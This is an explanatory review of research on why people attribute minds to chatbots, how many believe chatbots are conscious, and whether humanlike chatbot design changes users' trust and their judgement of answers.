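Lombard and Xu (2021), in *Social Responses to Media Technologies in the 21st Century*, reviewed research on what makes people respond socially to technology. They classed a face, eye gaze, gestures, a human-sounding voice and a humanlike or animal-like shape as primary cues, any one of which should be enough to trigger a social response. They classed language as a secondary cue because its effect depends on the wording. Friendly, informal language that refers to the speaker has more effect than formal language. They suggest that even a water bottle labelled "drink me" may get more of a social response than one labelled "drink it".

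A text chatbot responds to everything the user types, and Lombard and Xu held that responsiveness should be enough of a stimulus on its own. Their scheme might still make a chatbot seem a weak stimulus, since it has no face and often no voice. But they wrote before ChatGPT, when few programs could converse fluently on any subject the user chose, so their ranking may understate the effect of language.

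Later work has looked at which kinds of language make a chatbot seem conscious. *AI models as consciousness attributors* (2026) cites a survey in which emotional expression and signs of self-reflection mattered more than apparent knowledge. According to *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* (2026), phrases such as "I might be wrong" and references to a personal past have this effect. The survey also found that the same cue could make a chatbot seem more conscious to some respondents and less so to others. For example, some readers may be moved by a line about feelings, while others may see it as an obvious imitation.

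Companies choose many of these cues. In *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, Shevlin (2026) calls systems "anthropomimetic" if developers design them so that users will reliably attribute human characteristics to them. He points out that the model behind the first ChatGPT was no great advance in raw capability, but its developers had trained it for conversation, and this changed how the public dealt with it. Users' attributions are therefore partly a result of product design and can't be explained by ignorance alone.

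### Three influences on anthropomorphism

Cues alone do not explain why one person says goodnight to a chatbot and another treats it like a calculator. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, proposed that three things determine how readily people anthropomorphise:

- how easily knowledge about people comes to mind, and how well it seems to fit
- how much they want to explain and predict what the thing will do
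- how much they want company

People know more about being human than about being anything else, so they use that knowledge first to make sense of other things. In an article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business, Epley says that a human lens is the only one we have, and that a pair of eyes or a voice can be enough to bring human traits to mind. Conversation is probably an even stronger cue, since until recently almost only people could hold one.

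The wish to predict a system's behaviour matters when it does something puzzling. Suppose a chatbot clears out a user's inbox but keeps a dozen old newsletters. If she decides that it "thought they were important", she has an explanation she can act on by telling it that they aren't. An explanation in terms of tokens and probabilities would be more accurate but wouldn't help her decide what to do next. Many of Degachi and colleagues' participants could not have given such an explanation for a particular answer anyway.

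How readily people see a mind in a chatbot depends partly on how much they want company, which varies between people and over time. Epley and colleagues predict that people anthropomorphize more when they lack a sense of connection to others. A user who has spoken to nobody all day may therefore see more of a mind in the same chatbot than she would after lunch with colleagues. The theory predates today's chatbots, so applying it to them is an extrapolation, but it accounts for differences between users that the chatbot's cues alone cannot explain.

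### Why knowing better may not help

Weizenbaum expected explanation to dispel the illusion. Once someone has explained a program's workings in plain language, he wrote, "its magic crumbles away". The case of Blake Lemoine suggests that this doesn't always happen. Lemoine, a Google engineer who must have had access to an explanation of how the company's language model LaMDA worked, announced in 2022 that it was conscious and sought legal representation for it. Few if any experts agreed with him, and his case proves little about engineers in general.

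*The Embodied Hijack* (Macrine, 2026) proposes that this response persists because fluent conversation was a reliable sign of a living body throughout human evolution. Anything that conversed fluently and adapted its replies to the listener had such a body, with its own survival at stake, so people had no need to check for one separately. They still make the same inference when they talk to a chatbot, even though it has no body. The theory concerns people who fully accept that a chatbot has no inner life, yet soften a refusal so as not to hurt it or feel chastened when it disagrees. Macrine excludes habits such as typing "please", which may be mere convention.

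Macrine's paper is theoretical, but its prediction conflicts with Heyselaar's. If novelty drives the response, it should fade as people get used to chatbots. If the quality of the imitation drives it, the response should persist, or grow as chatbots improve, whatever users know about them. Heyselaar cites a study in which people chatted with a bot for three weeks and found it less likeable and less believable with each conversation. But Colombatto and Fleming (2024), in *Folk psychological attributions of consciousness to large language models*, surveyed 300 Americans and found that attributions of consciousness varied with how often people used such systems. The University of Waterloo, where Colombatto works, reported that frequent ChatGPT users attributed more consciousness to it. This doesn't show that use causes the belief, since people who find a chatbot humanlike may use it more. Following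 the same users for a few years would be a better test.

### Intelligence and experience

People attribute a mind piece by piece. In *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) asked volunteers in online surveys to compare characters' mental capacities, for instance by judging which of two was better able to feel pain. The characters included a frog, a chimpanzee, a baby, a five-year-old girl, an adult woman, a man in a persistent vegetative state, God, and a robot that interacts with people (Bower, *Two dimensions of mind perception*).

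Factor analysis, a statistical technique that identifies ratings that rise and fall together, reduced the answers to two dimensions: experience, such as the capacity for hunger, and agency, such as the capacity for self-control. Later chatbot researchers often call the second dimension intelligence. God scored high on agency and low on experience. Theriault and Young (2014) note that people may see a robot as able to form complex goals but less able to feel pain or fear, and a baby as the reverse.

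Volunteers also thought that characters high in agency deserved punishment for a misdeed, and they most wanted to avoid harming those high in experience. This would explain how someone can be angry with a chatbot for a mistake without worrying about its welfare when they close the chat.

People's view of ChatGPT fits the robot's profile, with more capacity for intelligence than for experience. *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* (Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, 2025) reports a survey of 410 American adults, conducted in July and August 2024, who rated how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states on a scale from 1 to 100. The average was 59 for ten states related to intelligence, such as planning, reasoning and memory, and 12 for ten related to experience, such as fear, guilt and pleasure. The difference matters for trust because the two kinds of attribution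 were associated with different responses to the chatbot's advice.

Users probably attribute reasoning to chatbots more readily than feelings because they can see the results of apparent reasoning. When a chatbot plans a weekend trip, the user can read the plan and judge whether it is good. A person would need to reason to produce such a plan, whether or not what the chatbot does should be called "reasoning". For feelings, users have only what the chatbot says. It has no face to show emotion, and people know that a program can print "I'm sorry" without being sorry, as ELIZA did in 1966.

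*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) asked the American public and AI researchers which tasks an AI system could perform at a human level without subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. There was no task on the list that a majority of the researchers thought required it. People who hold the public's view and then meet a chatbot that does such work well will have to give up that view or conclude that the chatbot feels something.

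### How many people think chatbots are conscious

Colombatto and Fleming gave 300 participants a short description of ChatGPT and asked them to rate its capacity for conscious experience from 1 to 100. A third chose 1, which meant that it clearly had none. The other two-thirds chose a higher number, but that group includes anyone who marked 3 as well as anyone who marked 90. The survey therefore doesn't support the claim in Live Science's *Most ChatGPT users think AI models have 'conscious experiences'* that a majority believe chatbots have experiences "just like humans".

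In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 825 American adults and 582 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked how likely it was that some AI system already had subjective experience, meaning a first-person view of the world, with perceptions and with feelings such as pleasure or pain. The median probability was 5% among the public and 1% among the researchers.

The majority in one survey and the low median in the other are compatible because they summarise answers differently. Imagine that ten people give these probabilities, in per cent:

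0, 0, 0, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

In this invented example, seven of the ten people see some possibility of consciousness. The median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 5%, but a few high answers pull the mean up to 16.2%. The public's real answers had a similar shape, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16%. The researchers' mean was 12%, so a minority of them also gave fairly high figures.

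In a 2024 study by Colombatto and colleagues, 57% of participants rated ChatGPT's consciousness above the lowest point on the scale, but the median rating was 6 out of 100. Most people who allowed for the possibility evidently did not think it likely.

The two kinds of survey still measure slightly different things. A rating of 20 on a scale from "clearly does not" to "clearly has" could mean a one-in-five chance of full consciousness, or certainty about a faint kind of it. Colombatto and Fleming write of "varying degrees" of consciousness, which suggests the second reading, but the ratings alone don't show which one participants meant. Colombatto and Fleming also asked about ChatGPT specifically, while Dreksler and colleagues asked about AI systems in general.

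The gap between the public and experts also depends on the measure. Colombatto and Fleming contrast their two-thirds with specialists in neuroscience and consciousness science, who think it highly unlikely that language models are conscious. But the two-thirds would include a participant who marked 3 out of 100, who may also think it highly unlikely. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and the public the same questions and found no significant difference in when the two groups expected AI systems to have subjective experience, though most AI researchers are not experts on consciousness.

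Opinion may have shifted since these surveys, but the evidence on its direction is mixed. The share of participants who flatly denied that ChatGPT was conscious rose from 33% in Colombatto and Fleming's sample to 43% in the sample recruited 13 months later, a larger difference than chance would usually produce. The later study also included an advice-taking task, but this probably didn't cause the rise, since people who did the task first gave slightly higher ratings of consciousness. Fading novelty could explain the rise, but two samples are too few to establish a trend.

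Shevlin reports a more recent Global Dialogues survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries. About a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. They tended to mention behaviour that adapted to them, such as a gradual change of tone or a spontaneous question that seemed curious, rather than statements of empathy. Arabic speakers were much more sceptical than others, and southern Europeans were more open to the idea.

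A third is a lot, but the question was whether people had *ever* believed this. Someone who believed it for ten minutes one night would truthfully answer yes, but might still put the probability at 5% the next morning. Macrine's theory predicts this kind of difference between what people feel during a conversation and what they believe on reflection.

### Are the attributions mistakes?

Some attributions of mental states to chatbots are harmless whether or not machines have minds. Shevlin calls an attribution "ironic" if the person doesn't mean it literally, as when a reader worries about a character in a novel, and unironic if the person would stand by it when asked. Much talk of what a chatbot "thinks" is ironic or a convenient shorthand. But many users may not know which kind of attribution they are making, and Shevlin argues that it is hard to keep up a pretence when companies design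 their products to make people forget they are pretending.

Sceptics hold that people who sincerely attribute minds to chatbots are simply mistaken. *Deanthropomorphising NLP* (Shardlow and Przybyła, 2024) argues that calling a language model conscious is part of a wider problem with anthropomorphic language in journalism and research. A common sceptical argument is that the system only predicts the next token, so its behaviour can be fully explained without thoughts or feelings.

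Shevlin thinks this argument moves too fast. A complete description of someone's neurons would not make it false that she wants a coffee, because the two descriptions apply at different levels. In his view, everyday concepts such as belief and desire depend little on what a system is made of, though some other concepts depend on it more. He therefore takes seriously the idea that language models have beliefs and desires in a limited, graded sense. He leaves consciousness aside, so his argument supports a user's claim that the chatbot "believes" the shop is open on Sundays, but not Lemoine's claim that a chatbot was sentient.

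Consciousness is harder to settle because the evidence people normally rely on is less reliable for chatbots. People usually believe someone who says she is in pain because there is rarely a better explanation for why she would say it. A chatbot learned from human writing, so it could produce the same sentence whether or not it felt anything. An essay published by Closer To Truth, a series on science and philosophy, notes that chatbots' sophisticated behaviour derives from our own, and raises the question of how far behaviour should count as evidence at all. This objection weakens the evidence that chatbots have minds but doesn't show that they lack them.

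In Dreksler and colleagues' survey, researchers gave a median probability of 1% that an AI system with subjective experience would exist in 2024, rising to 25% by 2034 and 70% by 2100. The public's median estimates were 30% by 2034 and 60% by 2100. Respondents in both groups were only about 50% confident in their forecasts. The belief that a chatbot has subjective experience was probably wrong in 2024, but it could be right about a later system, and it would then be a mistake to dismiss that system's experience.

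For someone deciding what to let a chatbot do, it is more useful to ask whether attributing a mental state to it helps predict what it will do. Thinking "It thinks those newsletters are important" may help the user with the inbox write a better instruction. But if the chatbot deletes a contract and apologises at length, she may conclude that it feels bad and will be more careful next month. That inference relies on a human pattern that may not hold, because the apology doesn't change the model and next month's conversation may start without any record of the contract.

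## Whether a human-like chatbot is trusted more

Critics often argue that giving a chatbot a name, a voice or a friendly manner leads people to trust it too much. Research on other machines gives this claim some support. In a 2014 experiment by Waytz, Heafner and Epley, people trusted a self-driving vehicle more when it had a name, "Iris", and spoke in a recorded human voice. *Believing Anthropomorphism* (Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues, 2024) cites this result as one reason to expect a similar effect with chatbots.

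The claim that people trust human-like chatbots more combines several steps. A design cue such as a voice makes the chatbot seem more human-like, this impression makes users say that they trust it more, and their trust leads them to accept more of its answers. Any of these steps can fail while the others hold. A voice might make a chatbot seem more human without making it seem more reliable. It might also increase acceptance for reasons unrelated to human-likeness, for instance because some people find speech easier to follow than text. Most studies measure only two or three of these variables, and many record what users say but not whether they accept the chatbot's answers.

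### Voice and the word "I"

Cohn and colleagues tested two cues on 2,165 American adults. Each participant asked a mock chatbot 20 preset questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking, and received scripted answers. The wording was the same for everyone except the opening, which was either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found". About half the participants also heard a synthetic voice read each answer aloud.

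The voice made the system seem slightly more human-like, by less than one point on a scale that ran to 25. People who heard it also rated the answers as more accurate, although the text was identical. But they did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were generally just as likely to say they would check its answers elsewhere.

The word "I" had no general effect. It made answers about medication seem more accurate and less risky, but it made answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. The researchers speculate that "I" sounds like an expert when the topic is medication and like someone with an opinion when the topic is careers. They also suggest that people may have stopped reading a phrase that opened every answer.

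Participants who saw the system as more human-like rated it as more trustworthy. This correlation is hard to interpret because the human-likeness score included competence, alongside traits such as authenticity and awareness, and people have reason to trust a competent chatbot whether or not it seems human. The voice itself raised the human-likeness score but not overall trustworthiness, though the increase was so small that a matching change in trust might have gone unnoticed.

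*Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models* (Cohn, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern among 1,530 American adults. Voice raised the system's perceived human-likeness and accuracy, while its use of "I" had no general effect. Adults aged 18 to 26 rated the system lower than older generations did on human-likeness, trust and accuracy. But the study found no sign that voice affected them less, so being warier of chatbots in general apparently doesn't make people less susceptible to it.

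### Who takes ChatGPT's advice

Colombatto and colleagues recorded people's behaviour as well as their ratings. The 410 American adults who rated ChatGPT's mental states also each answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their own choice. The advice actually came from people who had done the task earlier, which let the researchers control its accuracy and format.

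The advice differed from the participant's answer on 39% of the questions, and participants switched in 58% of these cases. Switching barely improved their accuracy, which was 62.7% for first answers and 63.1% for final answers. The advice was right 62.5% of the time, almost as often as the participants' first answers. Since each question had only two countries to choose from, one side had to be right in every disagreement, so the advice was right in about half of them.

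Advice-taking in this experiment therefore measures willingness to defer to ChatGPT, not over-reliance. Deferring was reasonable for anyone who believed the advice came from ChatGPT, since the real ChatGPT would probably have done much better than 62%. Participants who happened to receive better advice were no more likely to accept it, and acceptance did not fall over the 40 questions. They had little chance to learn how accurate the advice was, because they received feedback only on attention checks about what ChatGPT had chosen.

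Participants who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT took more of its advice. Those who rated its intelligence ten points higher on the 100-point scale switched to its advice in roughly three or four more of every hundred disagreements. Participants who attributed more experience to it, such as happiness or fear, took slightly less advice. Colombatto and colleagues suggest that people treat memory and reasoning as signs of accuracy, while a system with emotions may seem volatile or biased.

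People who attributed more consciousness to the chatbot did not take more of its advice. The correlation was −0.10, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship. There was strong evidence against a positive relationship, but it was unclear whether the true correlation was zero or slightly negative. Consciousness ratings were related to how much experience and intelligence people attributed to the chatbot, and these two may have had opposite effects on advice-taking that largely cancelled out.

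Yet people who attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT said they trusted its advice more in general, with a correlation of 0.25. A researcher who had asked only about trust would have concluded that seeing a chatbot as conscious makes people rely on it.

Stated trust still correlated with advice-taking, at 0.41 when the question was about ChatGPT's advice in general and at 0.58 when it was about the countries task. Attributed consciousness correlated with general trust but not with advice-taking, which is compatible with general trust and advice-taking being correlated. If general trust were the only link between attributed consciousness and advice-taking, their correlation would be about 0.25 × 0.41, or 0.10. But other influences can reinforce that link or work against it, so any value between −0.78 and 0.99 is mathematically possible given the other two correlations.

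The gap between stated trust and advice-taking comes partly from how broad the question was. The correlation between attributed consciousness and stated trust was 0.25 for advice in general but only 0.11 for the countries task. A person may trust ChatGPT to discuss her sister's divorce without particularly trusting its population figures. Lee and See call this kind of difference the specificity of trust. Consistent with this reading, people who often used social AI applications such as Replika attributed more consciousness to ChatGPT but took less of its advice on populations.

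None of these correlations can show what causes what. Believing that ChatGPT is intelligent may lead people to take its advice. But a year of good answers could lead a user both to call it intelligent and to follow its advice, without the belief itself having any effect. Enthusiasm for technology could also raise both. Taking the advice during the experiment probably didn't cause the attributions, since intelligence ratings averaged 58 among people who gave them before the task and 60 among those who gave them afterwards, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This comparison can't rule out the influence of earlier use.

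*From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which compared the same people before and after they used a chatbot, has similar problems. Its 60 participants used sliders to adjust the chatbot's personality while they discussed stress, a nightmare and a team project with it. Their average trust rose from 3.57 to 3.85 on a five-point scale, but the first figure was for trust in AI generally and the second was for trust in this chatbot. Nobody used a version without sliders, so the rise may have come from spending a pleasant hour with a capable model.

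### Changing the design

Random assignment avoids these problems, because people who get different versions of a chatbot should otherwise be alike on average. Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025), in *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, used it with 2,400 people, 400 each from Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States. Participants chatted with GPT-4o about everyday subjects such as food, and they knew that it was an AI. The researchers varied two things:

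- **Design characteristics.** The human-like version had a human emoji and a local first name, wrote informally, and varied the speed and length of its replies. The machine-like version had a robot emoji and replied quickly in a neutral, uniform style.
- **Conversational sociability.** The sociable version was warm and empathetic, asked friendly follow-up questions and adapted to the user's style. The other kept to facts and the task.

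They based their choice of features partly on an earlier study, in which they asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% how well the chatbot understood their perspective, and 22.5% the speed of its replies. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when a survey question asked about it. Asking the question may therefore partly explain the high ratings.

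The human-like features made the chatbot seem more human-like, as intended. On a five-point scale from machine-like to human-like, the design characteristics alone raised the average rating by 0.204 and sociability alone by 0.181. Together they raised it by 0.386, about the sum of the separate effects. Neither had a detectable effect on how intelligent, competent or conscious people judged the chatbot to be.

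To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers had participants play a game with the chatbot for real money. Each player started with 100 points and could send any number of them to the chatbot, which received three times that amount and decided how much to return. A player who sent 40 points kept 60, and the chatbot received 120. If it returned half, the player finished with 120 points; if it returned nothing, she finished with 60. Players sent almost the same amount to the most human-like version as to the least human-like one, and the sample was large enough to rule out all but small differences. Answers to direct questions about trust, including whether the chatbot's information was correct, did not differ significantly either.

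The most human-like version of the chatbot led people to send more messages, though the effect was fairly small. The chatbot also wrote more, so part of the effect may have come from each side's longer messages encouraging the other to write more. A company that wants longer conversations would therefore have a motive to make its chatbot human-like even if this didn't increase trust.

Schimmelpfennig and colleagues think human-likeness had no effect on trust because it had not changed perceived competence. They conclude that human-likeness raises trust only when people also think the system is competent and shares their goals. This is plausible, but they did not vary competence or goals, so their experiment doesn't test it. The trust game also measures a particular kind of trust. The researchers told players that the chatbot wanted to maximise its own points, so sending it points required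 some faith in its generosity. A user without that faith might still believe what the same chatbot says about oven temperatures.

The averages may hide differences between countries. In Brazil, human-like features raised users' stated trust, their wish to use the chatbot again and their tendency to see it as a friend. In Japan, the version with human-like design but little sociability lowered all three. The researchers suggest that Japanese users' familiarity with human-like machines makes them quicker to notice when one seems inauthentic.

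These national results are much weaker evidence than the averages. Each version had only about 100 users per country, enough to detect moderately large effects but not small ones. The researchers also compared three versions with the plainest one on six outcomes in six countries, a total of 108 comparisons. At the usual 5% threshold, about five of these would appear significant by chance if the design had no effect. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues call the country analyses exploratory, but they also conclude that features which build trust in one country may reduce it in another. The results justify larger studies in Brazil and Japan, but are too weak to justify designing a different chatbot for each country.

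### Warmth, competence and empathy

Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, did vary competence. Their 115 participants each had 18 exchanges with a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0. For about half of the participants, the researchers set the chatbot's warmth and competence to a minimal, medium or maximal level, in all nine combinations. For the others, they varied cognitive empathy (working out what another person is thinking or feeling) and affective empathy (sharing the feeling) in the same way.

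Participants discussed biology, American history, healthy living or relationships, and rated the chatbot on scales from 1 to 7. Raising each trait from its minimal to its maximal level had these average effects:

| Trait | Change in human-likeness | Change in trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warmth | +1.3 | +0.6 |
| Competence | no clear change | +2.3 |
| Affective empathy | +0.5 | no clear change |
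| Cognitive empathy | +0.4 | +0.5 |

Users' trust in a chatbot can evidently change without a change in how human it seems, and vice versa. Users trusted a more competent chatbot much more but did not see it as more human. When a chatbot appeared to share the user's feelings, it seemed more human but gained no trust. Warmth increased both, but its effect on trust was only about a quarter as large as that of competence.

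Warmth and cognitive empathy, which raised trust, also raised participants' ratings of the chatbot's competence, by 0.4 and 0.8 points, but affective empathy didn't. Perhaps people trusted the warmer and more perceptive versions because these seemed more capable, and seeming human was a side effect. Understanding what a user is worried about is an ability that matters for giving advice, and a chatbot doesn't show it by saying it is heartbroken for her. The experiment didn't test this explanation directly, but the explanation would also fit the finding that human-like features had no effect on trust in Schimmelpfennig and colleagues' study.

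Most of the gains in human-likeness and trust came between the minimal and medium levels. Going from medium to maximal warmth, for example, made no clear difference to either. Commercial chatbots are already fairly friendly, so extra friendliness may add little. The chatbot seemed more human when people discussed relationships or healthy living than when they discussed history or biology, but they trusted it about equally across these topics.

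Kadambi and colleagues measured only ratings, and their participants were on average 21 years old, recruited from in and around a university. Each participant saw many versions in a row, which probably made the differences more noticeable than in ordinary use. The competence setting changed the quality of the answers, so people who trusted the incompetent version less were probably right to, and the large effect of competence is partly a sign of good calibration. The results do not fully support the paper's statement that the most human-like chatbots were both capable and kind, since competence had no significant effect on human-likeness.

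### Warm chatbots and real choices

Two experiments by one Dutch team tested whether a chatbot's warm manner changes people's final answers and decisions. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six difficult multiple-choice questions, such as which non-primates were the first to recognise themselves in a mirror. A chatbot gave each person three right and three wrong answers, and participants could also consult any other source. Half had a neutral chatbot, and the rest had one that used emojis and greeted every question with "Amazing question!"

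When the chatbot was wrong, participants agreed with the warm version more often than with the neutral one. The estimated effect was 0.72 in log-odds, which means that warmth about doubled the odds of agreement. A person with an even chance of accepting a wrong answer from the neutral version would accept it from the warm one about two times in three. Of the experiments on chatbots' manner discussed so far, only this one found that manner increased over-reliance.

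The result is less solid than it looks. Yazan and colleagues emphasise the wrong answers, but their estimate for right answers was nearly as large, at 0.66, and only just missed the usual threshold for significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to accept the chatbot's answers in general, which would increase over-reliance and reduce under-reliance. The estimate for all answers together was 0.47, which could be due to chance. People with the warm chatbot also did not get clearly fewer questions right when it misled them. Each question had four options, so people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still pick another wrong one.

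The team's other experiment suggests the opposite. For *Personalized to Persuade* (Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang, 2026), 407 people in the United Kingdom read about a fictional city that planned to build flood barriers. Experts recommended setting aside money for the project's risks, which would leave less for other public services. Participants decided whether to approve this budget, talked to an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 that argued the experts had exaggerated the risks, and then decided again. Some had a warm assistant, some had one that explained its points through their job or hobbies, some had one with both traits, and the rest had a plain one.

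The plain assistant was the most persuasive. Adding either warmth or personal examples alone reduced the shift in people's confidence in the experts by about 7 points out of 100, but an assistant with both features was about as persuasive as the plain one. The researchers suggest that emojis may have made the warm assistant seem less competent, or that praise and personal references may have looked like attempts to persuade, but they tested neither idea.

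The assistant's manner had no detectable effect on people's decisions. Between 54% and 60% of those who had first approved the budget rejected it after talking to the assistant, depending on the version. Many people thus followed an AI system over experts even when it had no friendly touches. Removing emojis and compliments from a chatbot may therefore do little to stop people deferring to it. The result doesn't show that people were wrong to defer, since neither approving nor rejecting the budget was the correct answer.

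Neither feature changed trust significantly. People who considered the assistant more competent were more likely to reject the budget, whereas feeling emotionally at ease with it did not predict their decision. Participants rated their trust after deciding, so some may have rated the assistant as competent because it had convinced them. Still, the pattern resembles the one for ChatGPT's population advice, where people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT tended to defer to it more, but attributing feelings to it was not linked to more deference.

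The two experiments may have produced conflicting results because their tasks differed. Someone who has no idea which animal recognised itself in a mirror can judge the answer by little besides the chatbot's manner, unless she checks another source. In the flood scenario, participants had an expert assessment and a set of arguments to weigh. Yazan and colleagues similarly propose that warmth matters mainly when people are uncertain. The difference could also be due to chance, since the first result was borderline.

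### When the claim holds

Human-like features seem most likely to raise trust in a chatbot when they also make it seem more capable. Understanding what a user is really asking does this, but a first name and a human emoji probably don't. The claim that human-likeness raises trust is also better supported for what people say than for what they do. Voice can make the same text seem more accurate, but nobody in those studies had to act on it. In the experiments that measured money or decisions, human-like features mostly made no detectable difference.

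The experiments lasted minutes rather than months, and they dealt with recipes, country populations and an imaginary city. They leave out some of the cases that worry critics most, such as a person who has confided in a chatbot every evening for a year and now asks it whether to leave her husband. Colombatto and colleagues point out that attributed emotions may matter more for this kind of advice, a possibility their task could not test.

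Human-likeness may also affect trust more after a chatbot makes a mistake than before. Colombatto and colleagues cite a 2016 study by de Visser and others in which people who saw an automated adviser err lost trust in it more slowly if it was more human-like. If the same is true of chatbots, a user might be no quicker to give a human-like chatbot access to her email than a plain one, but slower to remove that access after a mistake.

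## How users decide whether an answer is right

A user asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. She isn't a pharmacist, so she can't check the answer against what she already knows. Unless she looks it up or asks someone, she has to judge it by how fluent, detailed and confident it sounds, whether it has links, and whether the chatbot was right last time.

These cues work fairly well with people. A pharmacist who hesitates probably has a reason, and one who can explain a drug interaction at length probably understands it. The cues work less well with a chatbot, which can produce a long, confident explanation for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. The Copilot users who took a footnote as proof showed that links have the same weakness.

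### Calibration and discrimination

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well people can judge an answer by reading it. They compared model confidence, the probability the language model assigns to its own answer, with human confidence, the probability a reader gives to the answer being right after seeing only the model's explanation. Chatbots don't normally display model confidence.

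The researchers define two gaps between the model's confidence in its answers and people's confidence in them. The calibration gap is the difference in how closely each matches the model's real accuracy. The discrimination gap is the difference in how well each separates right answers from wrong ones. A user can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, for example by correctly believing that four in five answers are right without being able to tell which.

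An invented example shows how the researchers scored calibration and discrimination. A reader is 90% confident in ten answers, of which six are right, and 60% confident in another ten, of which five are right. Her confidence is off by 30 percentage points in the first group and 10 in the second, so her average calibration error is 20 points. Her discrimination score is the share of all pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which she was more confident in the right one, with ties counted as half. She scores 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

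In the experiments, 301 Americans each judged 40 answers. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions from high-school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured the model's confidence from the probabilities it gave to the tokens A, B, C and D. For trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true".

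With ordinary explanations, people generally overestimated the models' accuracy, and their confidence was much less well calibrated than the models' own. They were only slightly better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 0.59 to 0.60, while model confidence scored 0.75 to 0.78. The models' internal probabilities therefore held useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations conveyed little of it to readers. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a topic did no better. For GPT-3.5, the calibration error was about 29 points whether or not they thought they knew the subject.

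The study's design may partly explain the size of the overestimate. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions to cover the range of model confidence evenly, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A random selection would probably have included more easy questions, so some participants may have had a fair idea of the models' usual accuracy but seen an unusually hard set. The design can't explain why participants were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, since a hard set still contains both.

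### Longer explanations and expressions of doubt

In a second experiment, the researchers changed the explanations. Each began with a statement of low, medium or high confidence ("I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure", "I am sure") and was long, short, or only that statement and the answer. For GPT-3.5, the typical lengths were 115, 34 and 9 words.

Readers were least confident when the model's wording expressed doubt. Their confidence also rose with the length of the explanation, from none to a single sentence to a long one. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with single sentences, and the evidence favoured no difference.

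Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people were reading shallowly and using length as a cue. The habit is understandable, because a person who can write 115 words about two colliding carts has usually studied some physics. But a reader who knew no physics could not have checked the reasoning, so the longer explanation mainly reassured her.

The researchers suggest, but did not test, two reasons why models write such persuasive explanations for answers they give a low probability. One is that models are trained on human raters' preferences, so they will produce more long, detailed explanations if raters like them. The other is that the answer comes before the explanation. The model then generates an explanation that is likely to follow that answer, and such explanations usually defend it.

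### Matching the wording to the model's confidence

If readers respond to "I am not sure", a chatbot could help them by including it only when model confidence is low. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the benefit by reanalysing the ratings from the second experiment, keeping only those where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as when a low-confidence answer expressed doubt. In this subset, both gaps were clearly smaller than with ordinary explanations.

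Participants' own answers did not become more accurate, though. In the multiple-choice experiments they also had to give an answer, and in 82% of cases they chose the chatbot's. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the chatbot's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time. They could recognise a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to replace it. Recognising doubtful answers is more useful outside a laboratory, because the user with the blood-pressure tablets can ring a pharmacist.

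Even if a model communicated its confidence perfectly, the user would still be left with the model's own uncertainty about which answers are wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reviews measurements of how well models' confidence signals separate right from wrong answers to factual questions, and finds that they cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In the paper's example, a model that gets 25% of its answers wrong would have to withhold more than half of its right answers to reduce errors to 5% of the answers it gives. Out of 100 answers, the user would lose at least 38 right ones to avoid about 23 wrong ones. She might accept that loss for questions about medication, but for recipes she would do better to accept the 25 errors.

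### From one success to another task

A user who has seen a chatbot do well at one thing has to guess what else it can do, as people often do with each other. MIT's *Large language models don’t behave like people* gives the example of a friend who is fussy about grammar. You might expect that friend to be good at constructing sentences too, even though you have never asked them about it.

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain a difficult clause in her lease, and a solicitor confirms that the explanation is right. She now wants the chatbot to sort a year of photographed receipts by month, which seems easier. Before the lease question, she would have given it a 70% chance of sorting a batch without a mistake, but now she gives it 90%.

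With a person, that increase could be exactly right. Suppose half of the people she might ask are generally competent and half are not. The competent ones sort a batch of receipts correctly 95% of the time and explain the clause correctly 72% of the time, while the others do so 45% and 8% of the time. A person picked at random has a 70% chance of sorting the receipts correctly, halfway between 95% and 45%. But someone who has explained the clause correctly is nine times as likely to be competent as not, because 72 is nine times 8. That person's chance of sorting the receipts correctly is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 45%, which is 90%.

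This reasoning holds only if the same ability helps with both tasks. If the chatbot's success with leases is unrelated to how well it reads photographs, its reliability with receipts is still 70%. The user then gets mistakes in 30 of 100 batches instead of the expected 10.

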